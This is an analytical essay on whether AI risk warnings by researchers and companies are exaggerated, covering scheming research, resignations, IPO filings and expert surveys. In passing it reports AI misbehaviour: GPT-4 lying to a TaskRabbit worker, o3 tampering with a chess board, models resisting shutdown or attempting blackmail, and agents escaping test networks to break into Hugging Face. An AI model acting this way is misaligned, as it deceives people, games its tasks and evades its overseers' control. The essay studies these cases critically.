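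Some people sign warnings that go beyond their own beliefs without being paid to. According to Techdirt, many who signed the 2023 pause letter didn't think AI posed an existential risk, but wanted to draw attention to other dangers. Anyone who counted every signature as support for the extinction argument would have overestimated how many people accepted it. Signing isn't quite exaggeration, though, because the letter asked for a pause, which people can want for many reasons, and didn't ask signers to estimate the risk.

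### Do researchers gain from finding dangerous behaviour?

A scientist who discovers that an AI system deceives its users can expect citations and press coverage, whereas one who finds nothing unusual may struggle to publish. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines how such incentives may have affected studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

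Researchers who taught sign language to apes had a great deal to gain, since showing that apes could use language might have won them a Nobel Prize. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The researchers also lived with the animals and loved them, and they recorded the most impressive moments without checking how often such combinations would arise by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that apes could use language. He then recorded everything that passed between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

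In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues see similar conditions in research on scheming. Most of the papers come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who expect very powerful AI soon, and journalists report the results with references to killer robots. Summerfield and colleagues believe that most safety researchers are sincerely worried, but that this worry leads to errors because concerned people are prone to over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour. This bias would affect what researchers believe, so it could reach the public without any of them exaggerating.

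Summerfield and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI reported that the model had lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get the worker to solve a test designed to keep out machines. Later accounts often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. Summerfield and colleagues also discuss a study of cheating at chess. They accept that OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the game, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might simply be bad ones.

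Critics also argue that test results often seem frightening because of the cover story given to the model. A model told to reach a goal at all costs, and then told to shut itself down, will sometimes obey one instruction and sometimes the other. The same inconsistency would alarm nobody if the conflicting instructions were about which dessert to recommend.

Summerfield and colleagues consider the objection that researchers don't really think today's models are scheming and only fear that later ones will. They reply that this may be true of many or even most researchers in private, but that nearly all the papers use language implying otherwise. If so, the papers exaggerate what the researchers believe. But the main title that Summerfield and colleagues cite, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, is a claim about ability. A researcher could consistently believe that models can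 scheme when a test invites it but rarely do so in ordinary use. The claim about private beliefs is an impression, because nobody asked the researchers what they privately thought.

Another objection is that scheming would be so dangerous that researchers should treat any sign of it as evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that scientists risk groupthink if they let the stakes affect how they interpret evidence. This seems right about estimating the risk, but it doesn't rule out caution. A company can delay releasing a model because there is a 5 percent chance that it schemes, without claiming that it does.

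The paper's complaint about contrived scenarios has become somewhat weaker since 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face. But people still disagree about how to describe such behaviour. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report, describes systems that adopt malicious goals and try to hide them, while Yann LeCun thinks OpenAI's agents did what the company had asked.

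The collapse of ape-language research shows how exaggeration can damage a field, but that risk does little to deter any one scientist. A scientist who publishes a vivid paper gets the citations, while everyone in the field shares the loss of credibility if the claim fails. Critics from inside a field can correct exaggerated claims, and they earn recognition too, as Terrace did. Summerfield and colleagues thank Geoffrey Irving for comments on their draft, and he later told Palisade Research that the chance of human extinction was about one half. Irving evidently saw no conflict between grave worry and demanding better evidence.

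### What does it cost to resign?

Jacob Coxon gained a very large audience by resigning from Anthropic, but he gave up his shares in the company to do it. According to Globes, Coxon is a British researcher who spent the past three years working on how to train AI models. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's account of his Wall Street Journal interview, he found Anthropic's safety work sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across many tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

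Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months when he resigned. Employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, or become theirs to keep. Mills does not estimate the value of the shares Coxon gave up, but Globes cites estimates that the whole company could be worth about 2 trillion dollars. Coxon could have waited two months, kept the shares that vested and published the same warning. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably already received their shares.

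Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. This is a good answer to people who think he was advertising Anthropic, though he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Their price might rise if talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, or fall if it leads to strict regulation. Within days of his post, Sam Altman said it would be unwise for OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2026, citing growing concern about safety. Globes leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or OpenAI had already planned it. A public sale would have made it easy for Coxon to sell his remaining shares, so his warning doesn't look like an attempt to make money.

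Coxon's former colleagues also had shares at stake, and Big Technology expected the warnings to hurt both companies' plans to go public. Some colleagues will probably resent him if they lose money, even if others, like Evan Hubinger, support him in public. Coxon also became a target for people who thought his resignation was part of a plot.

His interviews were in some ways milder than the reaction to his post. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Someone who only wanted attention could have hinted at a cover-up. But he also told the Wall Street Journal that things might already be out of control by the end of 2027. That date is close enough for people to remember his prediction, although "might" would protect him if nothing happened.

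Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing shares worth roughly 1.7 million dollars, about 85 percent of his family's wealth, when he left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused. When the terms became public the following month, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said that it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, so Kokotajlo was able to keep his.

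When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, he expected to lose most of his savings, though in the end he lost nothing. He has since become much better known, partly through *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superintelligence that he published with colleagues in April 2025. His later fame doesn't prove that he resigned to get it, particularly given the loss he expected.

These two cases can't show what a typical critic gains, since we know about them only because their warnings became famous. Mrinank Sharma, whose resignation drew far less attention, left to devote himself to poetry. Others may have left over safety without saying anything publicly, and they wouldn't appear in any list of resignations.

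### Is AI safety a good route to status?

Most people who work on AI safety never resign with wide publicity, so their incentives come mainly from the rewards of an ordinary career. Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, disagreed about those rewards in an online discussion. They were trying to explain why AI specialists had given higher estimates of risk than superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

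One participant argued that a safety researcher's job and social standing depend entirely on the risk being high, which gives her a strong incentive to make it seem high. Another was baffled by the claim that safety work offered giant rewards, and doubted that it would rank among the best thousand careers for someone who wanted to be rich and famous. A third pointed out that the argument was too easy to reverse. AI developers' profits and reputations would suffer if people thought their products might kill everyone, so they have an incentive to play down the danger. The same argument would also apply to specialists in nuclear war or climate change.

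The argument about wealth answers only part of the charge, because people don't constantly compare their careers with the alternatives. Someone who has spent ten years on AI safety cares about her colleagues' respect, and she might lose some of it by announcing that the danger was negligible, even if she could earn more elsewhere. But the claim about job security is probably too strong. Another participant noted that many people in safety organisations have skills that other employers want. An engineer who changed her mind could move to an ordinary software job, though someone who only knows how to campaign against AI would have more trouble finding other work.

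The same argument applies to developers, but that doesn't make it false, since safety researchers could lean towards alarm while developers lean towards calm. It does mean that an incentive alone can't show who is misreporting, or by how much. Climate scientists would lose much of their importance if the climate stopped changing, yet Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues found them cautious rather than alarmist. Their professional norms evidently outweighed any wish to make the problem look bigger. AI safety is a younger field and, if Summerfield and colleagues are right, has weaker norms about evidence, so it may not show the same restraint.

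In The Batch, Ng gives a more specific account of how exaggeration might grow. He says he has watched people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time, partly because they feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements. The manager in Prendergast and Stole's model also sticks to his early position to protect his reputation, but the people Ng describes may come to believe what they say.

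Ng gives no figures or names, and he warns that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. He also says that he strongly favours open-source AI, which strict safety rules could restrict. The process he describes could apply equally to people who offer reassurance. Ng had argued in the previous year's Halloween issue of the same newsletter that exaggerated fears of AI do real harm, so he too had an earlier position to stay consistent with.

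## Do AI companies profit from warning that AI is dangerous?

AI companies probably gain from a reputation as the careful builders of a dangerous technology, but there is little evidence that talk of human extinction has raised their value or won them favourable laws. Critics accuse them of warning about danger to advertise their products, distract from the harm AI already does, and obtain rules that keep out smaller rivals. A company could do any of these things while its leaders fully believed their warnings, so benefiting from a warning doesn't show that anyone exaggerated.

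### Danger as an advertisement

Serazio thinks that talk of doom helps to sell AI. He writes that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history to explain what all their capital is for. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise thinks that stories of rogue AI generate press coverage and impress investors.

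*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), a Jacobin essay by Richard Seymour, extends the term "criti-hype" to warnings from people who build AI. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." For example, a critic who attacks a chatbot because it might take over the world accepts an extreme claim about its power and repeats it to a new audience. Vinsel's definition fits outside critics more naturally than AI developers.

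Seymour thinks these warnings depend on a confusion about goals. In his account, researchers say that a model has a goal because this helps them predict what it will do, then reason as if the goal were a cause inside the machine that could produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. He says a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. But a chess program has no inner life either, and it still protects its king because doing so helps it win. The comparison with a thermostat therefore doesn't settle whether a more capable program would resist shutdown in a similar way.

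Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. He says AI's builders see the danger as a reason to build it, because they think less scrupulous people will if they don't.

### Danger as a distraction

In December 1953, American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of smoking's harms by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives deal with unwelcome evidence differently, by talking about future catastrophes that make documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors.

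The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that the more people discuss what a superintelligent machine might decide, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do now. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but calls apocalyptic fantasies a useful distraction for anyone who opposes the proven ways of regulating a disruptive technology.

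The charge that AI companies warn of extinction to divert attention from present harms is harder to sustain because their executives talk about present harms too. In April 2026, Parmy Olson observed in The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that they had largely moved on from extinction to lost jobs and cyberattacks. She thinks these newer warnings are also marketing. If she is right, companies can use present dangers for publicity as easily as distant ones, and don't need to divert attention from them by talking about extinction.

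### Danger as a barrier to rivals

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of the regulatory charge in a 2023 essay, which borrowed the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported American states' bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors. Andreessen counts people who sincerely fear AI among the Baptists, and uses "bootleggers" for chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI suppliers and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. His firm invests in start-ups, so he also has a financial interest in the question.

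Ng makes a similar accusation in The Batch, saying that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who publish their models for anyone to use. From the political right, The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* makes the same charge against "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. The newsletter argues that the leading companies raced ahead without rules and now want to stop others from following them.

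In principle, a safety rule with a fixed cost burdens small companies more than large ones. Anthropic had revenue of about 35 billion dollars in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus by the blogger thezvi. A hypothetical safety audit costing 10 million dollars a year would take about 0.03 percent of that revenue, but 20 percent of the revenue of a start-up that brought in 50 million dollars.

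Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small firms. SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Ng accused a backer of the bill of a conflict of interest. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with a plan to frighten lawmakers into passing burdensome rules, at least for those three companies.

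The charges of distraction and of capture also imply opposite effects on regulation. Kayser-Bril thinks alarm helped the companies escape strict rules, while Andreessen and The Dossier think it brings strict rules the companies want. Both could be true of a company that would accept rules on future models, which it hopes to help write, instead of rules on the products it sells today. According to thezvi in *AI #191*, a leak in autumn 2026 showed that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress that was similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. The draft suggests Anthropic wanted regulation on its own terms, but it is poor evidence of a plot against small rivals, who would also find a weaker law easier to obey.

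### The models that were too dangerous to release

A warning about AI works best as an advertisement when customers want the dangerous ability. A company that withholds a model because it writes too convincingly, or finds too many software flaws, also tells buyers that the model is good at writing or security. A warning about human extinction is weaker advertising because no customer wants a product that causes it.

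In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could plausibly continue a passage of text. It published a small version but withheld the full one, citing the risk that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Olson writes that nothing happened except that people became more intrigued by what OpenAI was building.

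In hindsight, OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but it was right about the kind of harm, since people have used much better language models to produce spam and fake articles in bulk. OpenAI also had little to lose from the warning, because in early 2019 it was a non-profit with no product to sell. A month after the warning, it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested 1 billion dollars. The publicity came at a useful time, but nobody has shown that it influenced Microsoft.

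There is some evidence that the worry was at least partly sincere. Alexander describes Amodei, then at OpenAI, as constantly insisting to colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release. A company that only wanted attention would not have needed to argue this in private.

The second case is Claude Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic said that the model could find flaws in many operating systems, browsers and other programs. Some were "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, and set up Project Glasswing to help technology firms repair their software before a wider release of the model. Olson found the evidence unsettling, but said that without any insight into the model it was difficult to tell how far the warning was scaremongering. She also pointed to the slick video that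 accompanied the warning and to Anthropic's preparations to sell shares.

Later events make the Mythos warning look better founded than the GPT-2 one. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* recounts that in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got out of their test networks through previously unknown software flaws. Within about three months, then, a rival's system had done something close to what Anthropic feared. Misuse by people was also a known problem before Mythos existed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group using the company's Claude Code tool to attack roughly 30 targets, a few of them successfully. These events don't confirm every claim Anthropic made about Mythos, but they make its decision to restrict the model look reasonable.

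Even so, the announcement was good marketing, because it let the security departments of large companies know that Anthropic had a tool that could find holes in their software before an attacker did. But restricting the model meant giving up sales to everyone else, and a warning is more believable when it costs the speaker money. Olson mentions a subtler benefit. Studies going back to the 1940s have found that an argument is more persuasive when the speaker admits its weaknesses, particularly if the audience is educated or sceptical. A company might therefore gain trust by admitting faults, most easily if they are real.

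### Alexander's reply

Alexander rejects all three charges. He first argues that AI experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites a survey in which over half of AI researchers, most of them academics, put their p(doom) at 10 percent or more. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers who left AI companies and then criticised them.

Hinton is a weaker example than Alexander suggests, because he worked at Google until he started warning the public. The general point is still strong, since so many people with no stake in the companies share the fear that the companies can't have invented it. But they could amplify it. The Contrarian accepts that many people sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and argues that their view became the industry's standard partly because it suits the companies. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from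 AI* cites the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that the media treat people inside the industry as the experts, whether they predict wonders or disaster, and ignore critics or confine them to a "sceptics box". If she is right, the public hears about extinction mostly from people with a financial interest in AI, even though independent researchers also worry about it.

Alexander also argues that the leaders of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. A 62-page record dated 27 October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, shows him debating how to deal with AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest campaigners on the issue, and others. In 2017, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he mainly worked on safety. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to get ahead, and hoped that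 they could be made to cooperate. He proposed something similar nine years later in "We Must Pace the Frontier".

Alexander also recounts a story from *The New Yorker* about Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives that the leading labs could form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic race. As he remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. If he is right, at least one executive saw no commercial value in talking about safety.

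This history makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his concern to sell shares, but his beliefs in 2013 don't determine how strongly he expresses them in 2026, or to whom. Sam Altman's statements have varied much more. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* quotes him at a conference in 2015, before OpenAI existed, predicting that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there’ll be great companies". Early in 2023 he said the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and in May he signed the statement on extinction. Later that year he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

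Altman may have changed his mind each time, or he may have kept the same private estimate and emphasised different parts of it. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent can truthfully say either that AI might kill everyone or that things will probably be fine. His calmer statements came as OpenAI was growing from a laboratory into a large business. If his warnings were advertising, they should have become louder during that time.

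Alexander's last argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. How dumb they would be depends on how much a warning harms the company that makes it.

### Reasons to sound calmer

Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of Anthropic. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) values the stake at roughly 150 billion dollars at the offering price. If talk of extinction moved the share price by 1 percent, the founders would together gain or lose 1.5 billion dollars. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), says that a company whose models misbehave may be unable to grow as planned, and that ordinary investors "have every reason to question that path".

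Warnings also increase a company's legal exposure. If an AI system caused a disaster, its maker would struggle to argue in court that the disaster was unforeseeable when its chief executive had spent years predicting one. Insurance may not cover the damage. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's admission that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

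A company that wanted light regulation and a welcoming public would also have good reason to keep quiet about extinction, because many voters are already wary of AI. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, cites a national poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* lists public hostility and a possible crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress among investors' worries in November 2026.

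The heads of some large AI companies have played down the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wasn't at all worried about human-level AI arriving. This suggests that warnings don't help sell AI, since otherwise one would expect both men to have issued them. But they run established businesses that have more to lose from alarm than a young laboratory does, so their statements don't prove that warnings were useless to OpenAI or Anthropic.

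Critics and defenders also disagree about what the laboratories let their staff say. Seymour describes Hubinger's post as officially approved. Thezvi reports that AI companies discourage employees from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure and sometimes by refusing permission, and that Anthropic is especially restrictive. Neither writer provides evidence for these claims. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic after his post, which shows that the company tolerated it but not that it wanted him to write it.

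One version of the advertising charge survives these objections, which is that a company can benefit by seeming safer than its rivals. Ng describes a company that plays the saviour by suggesting that its competitors' products are dangerous and its own are safe. Amodei told *Fortune* that business customers want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic's reputation for safety also helped it hire people, including Coxon. These benefits require customers and recruits to believe that AI can go badly wrong, but a bank worried about leaked data would pay for a careful supplier without thinking about extinction.

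### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors can sue a company over false statements or important omissions in its prospectus, so what it writes there is the strongest test of its warnings. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026, journalists obtained a version in late September, and the company published its filing on 26 October. The State of AI, a small news site, pointed out in September that Anthropic had been able to talk about extinction at little risk until the subject had to appear in a filing signed by its officers and directors.

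Anthropic kept its warning in its prospectus, telling investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down or try something like blackmail. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages, or 28 percent. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed in June, gave them about 38 of 277 pages, or 14 percent, although its founder, Elon Musk, had been warning about extinction from AI for more than a decade.

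A long list of risks isn't strong evidence that a company believes in them, however. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list many risks when they go public. The law encourages this, because an investor who loses money will find it harder to sue over a danger the company disclosed. Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to list extinction as a risk even if its directors thought the chance was one in ten thousand. They had no similar reason to state a probability, which a plaintiff could quote.

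The difference between the filing and what people at Anthropic say elsewhere is therefore mostly one of precision.

| Subject | Public statements in September 2026 | Wording in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hubinger: more than 10 percent within a decade | Advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks" |
| Loss of control | Amodei: within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
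| Whether safety work will succeed | Hubinger: Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | "There can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful" |

The entries on Amodei's warning and on loss of control come from Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and the last quotation comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The sentences in the right-hand column are consistent with those in the middle column, but they would be equally true if the danger were a hundred times smaller. An investor who read only the prospectus would learn that extinction was possible, but not that a senior researcher thought its probability was above one in ten.

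According to thezvi, Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and tries to sound like a normal company. Thezvi also thinks Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Hubinger worries about superintelligence that arises in this way. Anthropic offers to admit outside evaluators, but it does not promise to slow down alone and thinks the rest of what Amodei proposed must apply to the whole industry.

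A company's refusal to slow down doesn't prove that its warnings are insincere. Kayser-Bril concludes that the executives who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause were insincere because they didn't pause. But a company that sincerely feared a race might still continue if it expected its rivals to do so. How much it spends on safety might be more revealing. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic gave no figure for safety spending in its draft prospectus, though it had said that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July. That seems little beside a 10 percent chance of extinction, although some safety research needs more thought than computing power.

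The prospectus is also written for investors, not the public. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that it contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second document for the public. For example, when Anthropic lists a backlash against the whole AI industry as a risk, it describes the harm to its own business.

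Anthropic used its caution as a selling point. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes its claim to take a "different approach from that of a typical company". But Amodei led with the benefits in the company's video for investors. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), he said that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if people managed it well, and added that Anthropic had to handle the risks carefully. If the company were relying on fear of extinction to attract investors, the video would have been a natural place to emphasize it.

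No other leading AI laboratory offers a similar comparison. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, but put off its listing until at least 2027.

### Did the warnings change prices or sales?

Investors seem to have cared more about Anthropic's finances than about its warnings. The company's valuation rose from 300 billion dollars in a December 2025 funding round to 965 billion in a May 2026 round, a month after the Mythos announcement. But its revenue also rose, from 1.2 billion dollars in the first half of 2025 to 16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which could explain the higher valuation even if the announcement had no effect.

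Coxon resigned on 8 September, and the draft prospectus leaked at the end of the month. In early October, prospective investors still thought Anthropic might be worth up to 2 trillion dollars. According to The Paypers, they lowered their estimate to between 1.4 and 1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and lowered it again in November after technology shares fell. Anthropic then sold its shares at 83 dollars, above its planned range of 70 to 78, and they closed 17 percent higher on the first day. So the talk of extinction didn't prevent a successful sale, but nothing in the timing suggests that it helped. We can't know what the shares would have sold for if Coxon had stayed quiet.

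There is better evidence on how AI companies advertise. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promoted themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Paid advertising therefore seems to promise help with work. Free publicity may work differently, since news editors prefer warnings to stories about productivity.

### Did they change the rules?

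Kayser-Bril argues from a sequence of events in Europe that alarm weakened regulation. In 2021 a European Commission document on the risks of AI didn't mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's statement on extinction and praised voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to water down much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. But the sequence doesn't show that one event caused the next, because companies had other ways of lobbying against the law. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 also kept rules on present uses such as hiring, and added duties for developers of the most powerful models.

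In the United States, the alarm about AI in September 2026 at first brought the leading companies more hostility than protection, and it did not quickly produce a cartel. The Dossier reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest companies were begging the government to regulate them. The Contrarian described a bipartisan safety bill as stalled, though states and cities were taking new action.

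Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) directly tested whether concern about extinction crowds out other concerns. In three survey experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried them more anyway. A September 2026 poll reported by thezvi fits this result. After weeks of talk about extinction, 64 percent of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80 percent expected widespread job losses.

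These findings answer only part of the distraction charge. Hoes and Gilardi measured the concerns of individual readers, who can worry about two risks at once more easily than politicians and journalists can work on both. Kayser-Bril's complaint is about politicians and journalists, and no comparable experiment exists for them. The Contrarian also makes the distraction charge, but it calls it good news that the September scare had more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation.

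## Do AI researchers say more or less than they privately believe?

Many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more even in surveys that report only group results, so the public warnings can't all be insincere. It is much harder to establish whether a particular researcher tells the public more or less than she believes, because surveys usually collect only one answer from each person rather than both a public and a private one.

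### What would settle it

A decisive test would ask all researchers the same question, with half chosen at random to answer publicly under their own names and the other half anonymously. Within each half, some would receive a bonus for accuracy and the rest a flat fee. If the named researchers' estimates averaged 6 percent and the anonymous researchers' averaged 10 percent, concern for reputation would be lowering public estimates by about four percentage points. If the bonus also changed the answers, survey responses would partly reflect habit or carelessness.

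Randomly assigning half of the researchers to answer under their own names and half to answer anonymously works better than asking each person both ways, because someone who has just given 6 percent under her own name will probably repeat it anonymously. Economists seem to do the same when they answer anonymous surveys with forecasts they have already published.

Researchers also have to trust the promise of anonymity, and someone who opens a survey through a link sent to her work address may not. A list experiment avoids this problem. One group reads four harmless statements about AI research and reports how many they agree with, but not which. Another group reads the same four and a fifth, that AI has at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40 percent of researchers accept the fifth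 statement, although nobody can tell which ones. If only 25 percent accept it when asked directly under their own names, the other 15 points are understatement. The method needs many people. Even with 800 in each group, and counts that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be about ten points.

A bonus for accuracy is harder to design, since nobody could pay or collect it after an extinction. One substitute is to ask experts what other experts will say later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts who answered such a question. On average, they predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario itself, and changed the wording after critics objected. A bonus for such predictions would reward researchers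 for knowing the consensus, which is the reward the test is meant to remove. It would be better to pay them for forecasts of nearer events, such as whether an AI agent will break out of its test environment within a year. Anyone who habitually overstated the danger would lose money, though skill at one-year questions may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

### The nearest evidence

The surveys closest to this test each ask one group of people once. AI Impacts, the research group led by Katja Grace, has the longest series. It surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For that round it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication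 Portfolio. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey by a University College London team, which invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI-related papers and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Field's survey of 111 experts, described earlier, asked whether they agreed with statements instead of asking for probabilities. In February 2026, leaders of the AI safety movement answered questions before a summit on existential risk, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, covers a poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, weeks after Coxon's warning.

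| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field, 2025 | Are catastrophic risks from AI generally overstated? | Safety researchers disagreed strongly; people in industry leaned towards agreeing |
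| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Could self-improving AI plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat, 8% not at all |

The 25 percent median for safety leaders includes only those who agreed to have their answers published. People with extreme estimates might have kept them private, but so might people whose low estimates would have surprised colleagues, so we can't tell whether the missing answers would raise or lower the median.

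The median in AI Impacts' survey doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but a small change in how worried respondents are can produce a jump like that, because most people answer such questions in round numbers. According to Portfolio, 51 percent of respondents in 2024 gave 10 percent or more. If 49 percent had done so, the median would have been lower, perhaps 5 percent again. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38 and 51 percent already gave at least 10 percent in the 2023 round, depending on how the survey put the question.

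### How the wording moves the answer

Almost all researchers give a number when asked for the probability of extinction, but few mention extinction when asked what worries them. The 3.4 percent who named existential risk are weak evidence that researchers don't take it seriously, or that AI Impacts' question puts the idea into their heads, because no worry dominated the open question. Even the most common, malicious use, came from only 10.6 percent of those who answered. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" (4 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent) separately from existential risk. Together the three could make up as much as 8.4 percent, about the same as misinformation.

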